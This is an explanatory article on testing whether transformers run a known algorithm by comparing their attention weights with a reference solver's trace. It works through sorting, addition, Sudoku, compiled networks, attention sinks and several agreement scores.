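# Testing whether a transformer follows a known algorithm by comparing its attention with the algorithm's trace

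## What the test asks and what attention records

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the numbers in a list. Its characteristic component, attention, lets the computation at one position use information from other positions. Transformers learn their procedures from examples, so a trained one may reach right answers by a method its designers did not expect. For some tasks, people already know a good procedure, and a researcher can test whether the network follows it. The researcher runs this procedure, called the reference algorithm, on the same input as the network and records what it reads and writes at each step. The researcher then checks how closely the network's attention matches this record, called the reference trace.

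### Same answers, different procedures

Comparing a network's attention with an algorithm's trace is useful because two algorithms can give the same outputs on every test and still differ on other inputs. Consider two ways to sort a short list of numbers. The first finds the smallest number, crosses it off, writes it down, and repeats this with whatever is left. The second uses a sheet printed with the numbers 1 to 100, ticks every number that occurs in the list, and then copies out the ticked numbers from top to bottom. If the test lists contain only numbers on the sheet and never repeat a number, the two procedures give identical outputs on every test. But on the list 7, 3, 7, the first gives 3, 7, 7 and the second gives 3, 7. A perfect test score therefore doesn't show which procedure a network has learned, or what the network will do with a repeated number.

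In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of distinct whole numbers. The networks all reached perfect accuracy on random lists, but each had learned one of two sorting algorithms. Those that learned one of the algorithms made mistakes on shuffled runs of consecutive numbers, such as 41, 39, 42, 40. They got 89% of the predictions right on such lists, while the other networks got all of them right. Random testing has almost no chance of revealing this difference, because Gatmiry and colleagues estimate that only about 1 in 10³⁹ random lists of 32 numbers drawn from 1 to 256 is fully consecutive.

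Three claims about a network that sorts well are easily confused. The first is that it computes the right function, which concerns only its inputs and outputs. The second is that it reads the items the solver reads, which concerns where its information comes from at each stage. The third is that it performs the solver's steps, which concerns what it does with that information. People usually mean the third when they say that a network "has learned the algorithm". Accuracy does not establish the second or third claim. A network can also read the right items and still give the wrong answer, if it garbles a number after fetching it.

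Networks can read the same items but perform different steps, as they do in modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59 and found two procedures that both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The "Clock" procedure adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the inputs together. The "Pizza" procedure takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the disc it falls in, for which absolute values are enough. Both procedures use both numbers, which are the only items to read, so a list of the items read would be the same for each. Zhong and colleagues had to tell the procedures apart by other signs, such as whether the network's score for the correct answer varied with the difference between the two inputs, as it does for Pizza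 but not for Clock.

Comparing attention with a solver's trace gives direct evidence about the transformer's reading pattern but only indirect evidence about its algorithm. The strength of that indirect evidence depends on the task. When a task has two inputs and one step, almost any procedure reads the same things. Fewer procedures would match a solver that makes twenty reads in a particular order, each depending on the result of the one before.

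### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens from its vocabulary as input. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and single numbers in the sorting networks above. Each token has a position in the sequence. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

Many researchers now describe this stack as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every position has a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer reads from this total and adds its result back in. A layer has two parts: a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each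 position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at a position into a score for every possible output token. GPT-2 small, a language model that recurs in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

To decide where to read, a head computes three vectors at every position by multiplying the incoming vector by three learned matrices. The query at the reading position expresses what the head is looking for, the key at every other position expresses what can be found there, and the value is the content that the head will carry away. If *i* is the reading position and *j* a position it might read from, the attention weight from *i* to *j* and the head's result at *i* are

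$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value vectors and *d* is the length of the list of numbers in each key. The first formula is the softmax. It turns arbitrary scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and three equal scores become a third each. In networks that write their output from left to right, the sums run only over the current position and earlier ones, so no position can read ahead. The head then multiplies its result by one more learned matrix before adding it to the residual stream.

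An attention weight is the share a head gives to one position when it combines information for another. Researchers dispute how far these weights explain a network's output, but their role in the computation is clear. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) call attention naturally interpretable because the weight is how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another.

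Attention weights don't show what information a head passes on. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while the value vectors and the matrix that writes the result into the residual stream determine what it carries away. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two choices are completely separable. A head could therefore put 0.9 of its weight on the number that the solver reads and pass on only whether that number is even. The weights also don't show what the MLP blocks do. In the more fragile of the sorting networks, Gatmiry and colleagues found cases where the head gave most weight to a wrong number and the network still produced the right one. They hypothesize that attention gathers a handful of candidates and that the MLP blocks, with the final output step, select among them. If so, the attention weights would miss part of the sorting.

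### Attention sinks

The attention weights from each position must sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If no key fits the query, the weight still has to go somewhere, and in trained networks it tends to collect on a position that contributes little information. Such a position, often the first, is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, stresses that high attention alone does not make a token a sink; the token must also contribute little relative to the attention it receives.

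Sinks are very common in language models. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that on ordinary text, the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average in 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. They also trained models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights did not have to sum to 1. No sinks appeared in these models, which is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule is at least part of the cause.

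A sink can absorb a lot of attention weight without doing much harm because its value vector is very short, so even a large weight on it adds little to the head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compares the length of the sink's value vector with the typical length in the same head, across five open-weight models. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30.

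### How to read an attention table

Suppose a network is sorting the list 7, 3, 9. Its sequence consists of a start marker, the three numbers, a separator, and the output it has written so far, 3 and 7. At each position from the separator onwards, the network must produce the next number of the sorted list. The table below gives invented attention weights for one head. Each row is a reading position, and each column is a position it can read from.

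| Reading position | Start marker | 7 | 3 | 9 | Separator | 3 (output) | 7 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator, must produce 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.02 | 0.03 | – | – |
| 3 (output), must produce 7 | 0.25 | **0.62** | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | – |
| 7 (output), must produce 9 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.35** | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each row sums to 1, but the columns have no fixed sum. A dash marks a position that does not exist yet when the network computes that row.

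Now take as reference algorithm the rule "find the next larger number in the input". It takes the 3 first, then the 7, then the 9. Rewriting these reads as pairs of positions gives the reference pattern: the separator should read from the input 3, the output 3 from the input 7, and the output 7 from the input 9. Bold type marks those cells. (An ordinary computer would have to scan the list to find each of these numbers. A head compares its query with all the keys at once, so this pattern includes only the number taken.)

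In the first two rows, the largest weight falls on the cell given by the solver's trace. In the last row, the start marker gets 0.58 and the trace's cell, the 9, gets only 0.35. But if the start marker is a sink whose value vector is a tenth as long as the others, it contributes 0.058 units of length to the result, against 0.35 from the 9, so most of the head's output at that position still comes from the 9. The table's score therefore depends on how the scorer treats the first column.

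### From grammar to solvers

The idea of comparing attention with an outside standard began in linguistics. Many grammars describe a sentence by dependencies, links between a word and the word it depends on: in "the dog chased a cat", "cat" depends on "chased". Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, asked how much of GPT-2 small's attention runs along such links. They computed, for each head over thousands of Wikipedia sentences,

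$$\text{DepAl} = \frac{\sum \alpha_{ij}\, \text{dep}(i,j)}{\sum \alpha_{ij}}$$

where dep(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the two words stand in a dependency relation and 0 if they do not, and the sums run over all pairs of positions in all the sentences. The result is the share of attention that connects grammatically related words. On average 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, and they left that part out. With the bold cells of the sorting table in place of the grammatical links, the same formula gives 0.52 with the start marker included and 0.84 without it.

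Attention followed dependencies most closely in the middle layers. The best single head scored 0.42, but position alone accounts for that score. The head attends to the previous word almost regardless of what that word is, and neighbouring words in these sentences have a 42% chance of being related.

Clark and colleagues used a stricter measure on another language model, BERT. They treated the word each head attended to most as its prediction of the grammatical link, and checked these predictions against the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text annotated by hand. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always chooses the word a fixed number of places away. No head did well on grammar as a whole. The best reached 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do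 Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, similarly found heads that specialised in single relations but none that did well across all of them. This line of work has since grown large, but most of it is still observational. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformer language models and found that only 19% intervened on the network to see what its behaviour depends on.

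Grammar has weaknesses as a standard that are unrelated to the networks. Annotators follow conventions, and a head can depart from a convention without being wrong. Clark and colleagues found a head that attached the possessive ending *'s* where the annotation attaches the noun before it, and they counted this as correct. Hand annotation is also slow, so researchers often use a program to parse the text, and the program's mistakes become part of the standard. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) tabulates seven attention studies, four of which relied at least partly on automatic annotation. Finally, a dependency tree describes a finished sentence and gives no order of steps that a network might follow.

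A solver avoids these problems because its trace follows exactly from the input, without an annotator. A researcher can also produce traces for as many inputs as the experiment needs, including inputs built to rule out a match by position, such as lists in which the next larger number is rarely adjacent. The researcher still has to choose a solver, and that choice matters a good deal.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) gives an early example. It introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, so each program implies a definite pattern of attention. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks as their programs and compared the attention patterns by eye. On a task of counting how often each token occurs, with a marker at the start of the input, the learned attention matched the program.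 On sorting it did not, although the best network reached 99.96% accuracy. In their sorting program, each position looks at all the smaller tokens, counts them to find its own rank, and moves its token to that place. This differs from the next-larger-number rule, and the trained networks seem to have used a third method. Networks with a single layer, one fewer than the program needs, sorted about as well and spread their attention fairly evenly over the whole input. Weiss and colleagues concluded that these networks were exploiting the fixed alphabet of 100 tokens by counting how often each one occurs and working out the sorted list from the counts, which is the tick-sheet method with tallies instead of ticks.

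## Choosing a solver and recording what each step reads

Weiss and colleagues compared their trained sorting networks with a correct program, but the networks had found another way to sort. Building a reference pattern therefore begins with a choice of solver. The rest is mostly bookkeeping, though some of the bookkeeping decisions matter a good deal too. The researcher:

1. picks a solver that the network could plausibly run;
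2. runs it on the same input as the network and logs every value that each step reads or writes;
3. maps each logged value to the token position where the network could find it;
4. decides whether each step has to happen in a particular layer;
5. merges steps that one layer can do at the same time.

The result is a list of pairs, each containing a reading position and the position it reads from, like the bold cells in the sorting table.

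### Which solvers a network could run

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A solver with twenty steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, does not fit into one pass through 12 layers unless some of the steps can merge. (A network that writes out its working gets a fresh pass for every token, and its reference trace then becomes a graph over the written steps.)

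Among the solvers that fit, those with few dependent steps make better first candidates. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) trained graph attention networks on breadth-first and depth-first search. These networks are related to transformers, but each node of a graph can attend only to nodes it is connected to. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the nodes reached so far, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes and then backs up. On inputs larger than those in training, the networks averaged 94.8% accuracy on breadth-first search and 11.8% on depth-first search.

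The gap barely changed when Saldyt and Kambhampati lengthened the breadth-first training traces by listing one neighbour at a time, or when they simplified the depth-first ones. Trace length therefore seems to matter less than how many steps depend on each other. Breadth-first visits can run in parallel however the trace lists them. Depth-first visits probably have to run in sequence, although this is a conjecture.

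For some problems, the researcher can avoid assuming a particular solver by using only the reads shared by all dynamic-programming solvers, which build the answer from stored answers to smaller problems.

### Adding 478 and 256

The schoolbook method for addition works from right to left. Its log for 478 + 256 has three steps. The last column of the table shows which digits produced each carry.

| Step | Digits read | Carry read | Writes | All input digits behind the output |
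|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8, 6 | none | 4, carry 1 | 8, 6 |
| Tens | 7, 5 | 1, from the units | 3, carry 1 | 7, 5, 8, 6 |
| Hundreds | 4, 2 | 1, from the tens | 7, carry 0 | 4, 2, 7, 5, 8, 6 |

Suppose the network receives one digit per token, as 4 7 8 + 2 5 6 =, and then writes 7 3 4. A left-to-right network produces each token at the position before it, so it produces the 7 at the equals sign, the 3 at the output 7, and the 4 at the output 3. If we leave the carries aside for now, the log has six pairs: the equals sign reads the input digits 4 and 2, the output 7 reads the input digits 7 and 5, and the output 3 reads the input digits 8 and 6.

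These pairs run in the opposite order to the log. The schoolbook method reaches the hundreds last, but the network has to write them first, and to get them right it must first compute whether the tens produce a carry. The researcher can have the network write its answer backwards, units first, so that the two orders match. Otherwise, the reference solver must be able to start from the left.

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) describe such a solver, which they found by studying a one-layer transformer trained to add five-digit numbers. They split addition into small functions of a single column: its sum without any carry, whether it produces a carry, and whether its digits sum to exactly 9. For 478 + 256, the hundreds give 6 and no carry, the tens give 2 and a carry, and the units give 4 and a carry. No column depends on another's result, so one layer can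 compute all three at once. A second step then adds the carries to get 6 + 1, 2 + 1 and 4, or 734, so merging reduces three dependent steps to two.

The check for 9 is there because a column that adds up to 9 passes on any carry it receives. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units runs through every column. Quirke and Barez's network could handle 45 + 55 but had a high error on longer carry chains like this one. For each middle digit of the answer, the network's three heads read the digit pairs in that column and the next two columns to the right, which is not far enough to follow a long chain. A reference pattern for this network would therefore contain three digit pairs for each middle output digit, whereas the schoolbook log has one pair and a carry.

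### Decisions in the mapping

The solver stores the carry, but the carry has no token of its own. The researcher can leave it out, in which case the comparison tests only whether the network reads the right column. The researcher can also replace the carry with the digits that produced it, its ancestors in the log, or guess where the network keeps it. If the network writes the units first, the position that produced the 4 has already combined 8 and 6, and it may hold the carry in its residual stream for the next position to read. But the network could instead reread the 8 and the 6 and recompute the carry.

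A pattern that includes all ancestors allows that kind of recomputation, but it is much easier to match by accident. For example, a head that spreads its weight evenly over the six input digits has a third of its weight in the right place for every output digit if only the direct digit reads count. If all ancestors count, the shares for the three output digits are one third, two thirds and all of it, or two thirds on average. Every input digit is an ancestor of the leading digit of a long sum, so any attention to input digits would count as correct for that digit.

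The log can also list ancestors that don't affect the answer. In 478 + 256, the tens produce a carry whatever the units are, because 7 + 5 is already more than 9, so replacing the 8 and the 6 with any other digits doesn't change the leading 7 of 734. A network that doesn't use the units when it writes that 7 departs from the schoolbook log but isn't making a mistake. The researcher can find such cases with little computation by changing one input at a time and rerunning the solver.

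The expected pattern also depends on tokenization. If the network's vocabulary has a single token for 478 and another for 256, the pattern reduces to "read both numbers", which nearly every method of addition does. In other cases, one item covers several tokens. Adding up the attention over all of them gives longer items a higher score by chance. Counting only the last token is stricter, and it suits a left-to-right network because only the last position can have gathered the whole item. After the first layer, however, any position may hold information from other positions. In the sum above, the plus sign comes after 4, 7 and 8, so a head in a later layer could get the 8 by reading the plus sign. A pattern built from the original tokens would count that as a miss.

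The researcher also has to decide which layers to compare with each step. Assigning each step to a fixed layer makes the test demanding, but a network that does everything correctly one layer late fails it completely. Accepting a match in any layer avoids this problem but makes chance matches more likely. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the best match among them can look impressive even if none of them runs the algorithm. A compromise is to fix only the order, so that a step's reads must come in a later layer than the steps it depends on. Even this can be too strict if the network merges steps in a way the researcher did not foresee. With pointer doubling, for example, a network can follow a chain of eight links in three layers.

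### Sudoku: the rules and the reasons for a move

In the addition example, the pattern came from a solver's steps. A pattern taken from the rules of the problem is often easier to get, but it tests something else. Sudoku shows the difference. Every row, column and 3 × 3 box of its 9 × 9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others: eight in its row, eight in its column and four more in its box. These 20 cells form a static pattern, which is the same for every puzzle and at every stage of solving. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the 80 other cells puts a quarter of it on these 20.

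A step-by-step trace lists the cells that justify each move. The simplest move is a naked single, a cell for which only one digit is still possible. The cells holding the other eight digits justify it. They are all among the 20 cells that share its row, column or box, but the rest of the 20 play no part in the deduction and may be empty. If a 3 appears in both the cell's row and its column, either one rules out a 3, so the reference should accept either.

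A hidden single is a digit that has only one possible place left in some row, column or box, and here the two patterns can have no cells in common. Suppose the top-left box is empty, and there are 5s in row 2 column 7, row 3 column 4, row 5 column 2 and row 8 column 3. The first two exclude a 5 from the box's second and third rows. The other two exclude it from the second and third cells of the box's first row. So the 5 must go in row 1 column 1. None of the four cells that justify this move is among the 20 that share a row, column or box with that cell. Against the static pattern, a head that read exactly those four cells would score zero, while a head that spread its weight evenly over the 20 would get a perfect score.

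Two studies from 2026 measured attention in Sudoku transformers, comparing it with the puzzle's constraints rather than a solver's steps. In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) examined a small network that repeatedly applies the same four layers to update two states. The network receives the puzzle again each time it updates one state, but not when it updates the other. For each empty cell, they measured the share of attention on the 20 cells in the same row, column or box. In every layer, this share was higher in the updates that receive the puzzle. For cells with no rule violation among those 20, the difference in the last layer was 0.24, or about 47%.

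They also measured attention to related cells whose current digit broke a rule. In the first layer, updates that receive the puzzle gave these cells slightly less attention than the other updates did, but in the last two layers they gave them more. This measure is closer to a trace, because the set of these cells changes as the network revises its answer. But it identifies cells where the current answer is wrong, whereas a solver's log would list the cells that justify the next digit.

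Shen and colleagues then let the updates that receive the puzzle attend only to the 20 related cells, the cell itself and some prefix tokens. The network solved 12.8% of the puzzles under this restriction, compared with 55.2% normally. It solved none when 20 random cells replaced the related ones. Reading the related cells therefore matters, but it isn't enough for normal performance. The network may also need to read the distant cells used to find hidden singles, though the experiment does not test that. The restriction itself could also have hurt performance, because the network was not trained with it.

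In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) came closer to a step-by-step comparison because they trained their network on a solver's output. The solver places naked singles first, then hidden singles, and guesses only when it finds neither. Their eight-layer transformer learned to write out such solutions and solved 97.5% of the test grids. Each token names a cell and its digit, and a special marker follows the last clue. Kniazev and Fijalkow averaged the attention from this marker over 6,400 puzzles and mapped it onto the grid. Many heads in the middle layers concentrated on a single box, or on a band of three neighbouring rows or columns.

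They then replaced the output of three such heads with its average, one head at a time. The network's scores for illegal placements in the head's own region rose by between 0.94 and 1.69, while those in a comparison region fell slightly. So these heads help enforce the rules. But an average over thousands of puzzles doesn't show which cells a head read in any one puzzle, so it can't show whether the head read the cells that justified the next move.

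When several cells are ready to fill, the solver picks among them at random, so its log may not match the network's moves even when those moves are equally good. It would be fairer to build the step-by-step pattern from the digit that the network actually places and the cells that justify it. The problem of the carry also arises here on a larger scale. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that, at the marker, the network already holds a record of which digits are present in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Simple classifiers could read all 243 of these facts from the middle layers without error. A solver that kept such a table would consult it when placing a digit and would not need to look at the cells again.

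### Compiling a program into a network

A compiler can do most of this mapping automatically. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs in RASP, the language that Weiss and colleagues designed, into transformer weights without any training. The researcher gets the program's exact attention pattern and a network that is known to implement the program.

A RASP program moves information between positions by means of a selection, a yes-or-no table that marks the positions each position reads from. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives the resulting attention weights:

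$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_{l} M_{il}}$$

Here *M* is 1 where position *i* selects position *j* and 0 elsewhere. A position that selects four others gives each of them a weight of 0.25. If it selects none, the formula is undefined, so Tracr requires a start marker in every input to take the weight then.

Tracr first lists the program's operations and their dependencies, and works out what values each variable can take. It turns each selection into an attention head and each calculation within a single position into an MLP block. It assigns these pieces to layers by finding the longest chain of operations leading to each one, then merging pieces that can run in parallel. Finally, it gives every variable its own part of the residual stream and fills in the weights. Lindner and colleagues note that the layer assignment is correct but not always the most compact, and *Tracking Equivalent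 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it often uses more layers than the program needs. The compiled layer numbers are therefore one possible schedule, and a trained network may follow the same program on a different schedule.

Tracr's sorting program is a version of the rank-counting program by Weiss and colleagues. It uses one attention layer to count and a second to move the numbers. On the list 7, 3, 9, the three output positions read the 3, the 7 and the 9 in the second layer. The rule "find the next larger number" makes the same reads, so a reference pattern that covers only these final reads can't be used to tell the two solvers apart. Only the counting layer distinguishes them.

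*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler for a related language that also allows loops, which the compiler implements by using the same weights in every layer. Its interpreter runs the program symbolically, and the researcher can extract the value of every variable at every position before and after each part of a layer, which gives a complete trace already mapped to positions and layers.

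One of ALTA's example programs is schoolbook addition. Its network reads the whole input at once and fills in the answer at the positions of the second number, rather than writing from left to right, so it can start with the units. Adding two *N*-digit numbers takes *N* + 2 layers, so 478 + 256 takes five. After a layer sets pointers to the last digit of each number, every position in the sequence reads the 8 and the 6 in one layer, the 7 and the 5 in the next, and the 4 and the 2 in the one after that. Two heads make these reads, and four others look one place to the right to set and move the pointers.

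Every position computes its own copy of the carry and keeps it in the residual stream from one layer to the next. The program never has to move the carry between positions, so no head reads it and it does not appear in the exact attention pattern. The pattern also differs from the one derived by hand, in which only the position that produces a digit reads the digits behind it.

Shaw and colleagues give different programs for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s. One works through the string from left to right, with each position reading its neighbour's running result, and takes about as many layers as the string has digits. Another counts all the 1s in a single layer. Its attention head spreads its weight evenly over the start marker and the 1s. The marker has value 1 and every other position has value 0, so the head's output equals the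 weight on the marker. With three 1s in the string, that output is 0.25, from which the MLP block recovers the count. The start marker in this program looks like an attention sink, but its weight encodes the count, so a scorer who dropped the first column would lose that information.

Networks that Shaw and colleagues trained on strings of up to 20 digits behaved more like the counting program. Some could handle longer strings, but none was reliable on strings with more than 20 ones. Although this evidence comes from the networks' behaviour rather than their attention, it makes the counting program the better reference to try first. It also fits the finding that networks learn shallow procedures more easily.

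A compiled network can also be used to check the method. If the agreement score is low on a network built to run the reference algorithm, the mapping or the score contains a mistake. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, as Lindner and colleagues say of any interpretability method tested on compiled models, because these networks are unusually tidy. Attention in a Tracr network either goes entirely to one position or is split evenly among several, and each variable has its own space in the residual stream.

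To study a less tidy model, Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network into a smaller residual stream by training a single additional matrix. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. It seemed to store each number's target position as a value on a numerical scale, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each position. Training even one matrix was enough to change how the network represented the program's variables.

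To compare trained attention directly with an exact pattern, Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, a shortest-path algorithm, into graph attention networks. In the compiled Bellman–Ford network, each node attends to the neighbour that offers the shortest total distance from the start, or to itself if the search has not reached any of its neighbours. They found that the standard design had no natural place to add up these distances, because the length of a connection affected how much attention it received but not the content that attention carried. They modified the design so that it could implement the algorithm faithfully. A trained network without this modification would have to handle distances differently, so a mismatch with the compiled pattern may reflect the design more than a failure to learn.

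The compiled breadth-first network also breaks ties by attending to the lowest-numbered neighbour when several lie on equally short paths to a node. A trained network might break ties differently and still find shortest paths, unless its training data fix the choice. For both algorithms, the trained networks' attention was barely similar to the compiled attention in the early steps and then diverged from it.

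## Scoring attention against the reference pattern

An agreement score is a single number that measures how closely a head's attention weights match the reference pattern. Researchers have used several such scores, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. In the formulas below, *R*(*i*) is the set of positions that position *i* should read.

### What each score rewards

Attention mass is the total weight that falls on the reference positions:

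$$\text{mass}(i) = \sum_{j \in R(i)} \alpha_{ij}$$

This is Vig and Belinkov's dependency score, with a solver's reads in place of grammatical links. It doesn't measure how the head divides its weight among the reference positions. If the solver reads two digits and the head puts 0.9 of its weight on one and none on the other, the mass is still 0.9.

The top-1 hit rate is the share of reading positions at which the largest attention weight falls on a reference position. Clark and colleagues scored grammatical links this way. The metric ignores the size of the weights, so a top weight barely above the others counts as much as one of 0.99. It suits solvers that read one item per step, because when a solver reads two, the metric counts a hit if the largest weight falls on either one.

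Top-*k* overlap checks for all of them. The researcher takes the *k* positions with the largest weights, with *k* usually equal to the number of reference positions, and divides the number of positions that the two sets share by the number that appear in either set. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}(i) = \frac{|\text{Top}_k(i) \cap R(i)|}{|\text{Top}_k(i) \cup R(i)|}$$

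There is also a weighted version, which compares two full tables of weights. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, use it to compare a head with a short program written to imitate it:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, B_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, B_{ij})}$$

Here *A* is the head's attention table and *B* is the predicted one. To use this with a solver, the researcher must convert the reference set into weights, for example by giving two reference positions 0.5 each. If half of the weight in every row is in the right place, the weighted score is only 1/3, because the misplaced half counts twice in the denominator.

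The matrix inner product treats the two tables as long lists of numbers and measures whether they point in the same direction. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define it as

$$\langle A, B \rangle = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} B_{ij})^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}$$

where *B* is 1 at reference positions and 0 elsewhere. This differs from the familiar cosine similarity, which has no square in the numerator. The square makes the score favour concentrated attention. In the task that Sanford and colleagues study, each position has a single correct source, and a head that puts all its weight there scores 1. But if the solver reads two positions and the head splits its weight evenly between them, as it should, the formula gives 0.5. The ordinary cosine gives 1.

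The last score comes from training a simple classifier to pick out the reference positions from the attention weights. Its F1 combines precision, the share of the chosen positions that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct positions that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* counts the reference positions that the classifier picks, *FP* counts the other positions it picks, and *FN* counts the reference positions it misses. *Learning to Explain* (2026), which uses attention to predict the words that matter to a decision, adds up these counts over all inputs before applying the formula. This keeps inputs with only one or two reference positions from having an outsized effect on the result.

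*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a score of this kind, MechanisticProbe, and tests it on GPT-2 models trained to find the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers. The method represents each number by the attention it receives from the last position, averaged over the heads of each layer. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labels the number from examples with similar attention. The paper uses such a simple classifier so that it has little opportunity to learn the task.

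A classifier can use any consistent difference between reference positions and the rest. If a head consistently gave almost no attention to the reference positions, the classifier could identify them perfectly, even though the attention mass on them would be close to zero. A high F1 therefore shows that the attention weights contain information about the solver's reads, but not that the network makes those reads. The advantage of a classifier is that the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what each layer should do.

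### One row with and without its sink

Suppose a network adds 43 and 25. Its input is a start marker, the digits 4, 3, 2 and 5, and an equals sign. At the equals sign it must produce the first digit of 68, for which the solver reads the 4 and the 2. Here are invented weights for one head, with the reference positions in bold:

| Start marker | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | **0.20** | 0.12 | **0.10** | 0.05 | 0.03 |

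The attention mass is 0.30. A head that spread its weight evenly over all six positions would get 2/6, or 0.33, so this head seems to do slightly worse than one that ignores the input.

If the start marker is a sink, the researcher removes it and divides the other weights by 0.50 so that they sum to 1. The 4 now has 0.40 and the 2 has 0.20, so the mass is 0.60. Uniform attention over the five remaining positions would give 0.40, so the same head now does clearly better than chance.

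To compare rows with different chance levels, the researcher can rescale the score so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

where *s* is the score and *c* its chance value. With the sink removed, this gives (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.33. With the sink left in, it gives −0.05.

The next table applies the other scores to the same row. For the two scores that use only rankings, the chance value is the average for positions picked at random. For the others, it is the score for attention spread evenly over all positions. The weighted IoU assumes that the solver splits its reading evenly between the 4 and the 2. The table omits the classifier because it needs many rows to learn from.

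| Score | With sink | Chance | Sink removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Top-1 hit | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Weighted IoU | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Matrix inner product | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Four of the five scores are below chance with the sink and above chance without it. Top-2 overlap stays at 1/3 because the top two positions include one correct digit in both cases, whether they are the start marker and the 4 (with the sink) or the 4 and the 3 (without it). It matches the corrected mass only by coincidence. Correcting the overlap for chance, with the sink removed, lowers it to 0.05.

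Even after the researcher has dealt with the sink, the match looks fair by mass but almost absent by top-2 overlap. The overlap is low because the head attends more to the 3, which belongs to the other column, than to the 2. The mass stays fair because attention to the 4 makes up for this. For a solver that needs both digits, the low overlap reflects a real problem, though one row is far too little evidence for a conclusion.

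### How much attention sinks absorb

The invented row gives half its weight to the sink, about as much as real language models do. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports that the share of attention going to the first position, averaged over heads and layers, was 40% in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, 49% in Qwen-3-14B and 65% in two Llama models.

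Adler and colleagues' measurements also include a real case of the reversal in the table. They measured how much attention goes to each model's 1,000 most frequent tokens. In GPT-2 small, these tokens fill 66% of the positions in ordinary web text but receive only 42% of the attention. Leaving out the first position raises their share of attention to 70%, slightly more than their share of the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, it raises their share from 23% to 67%, against 64% of positions. After correction for chance, both models show a small preference for common tokens (about 0.10 and 0.07), although the raw figures suggested strong avoidance.

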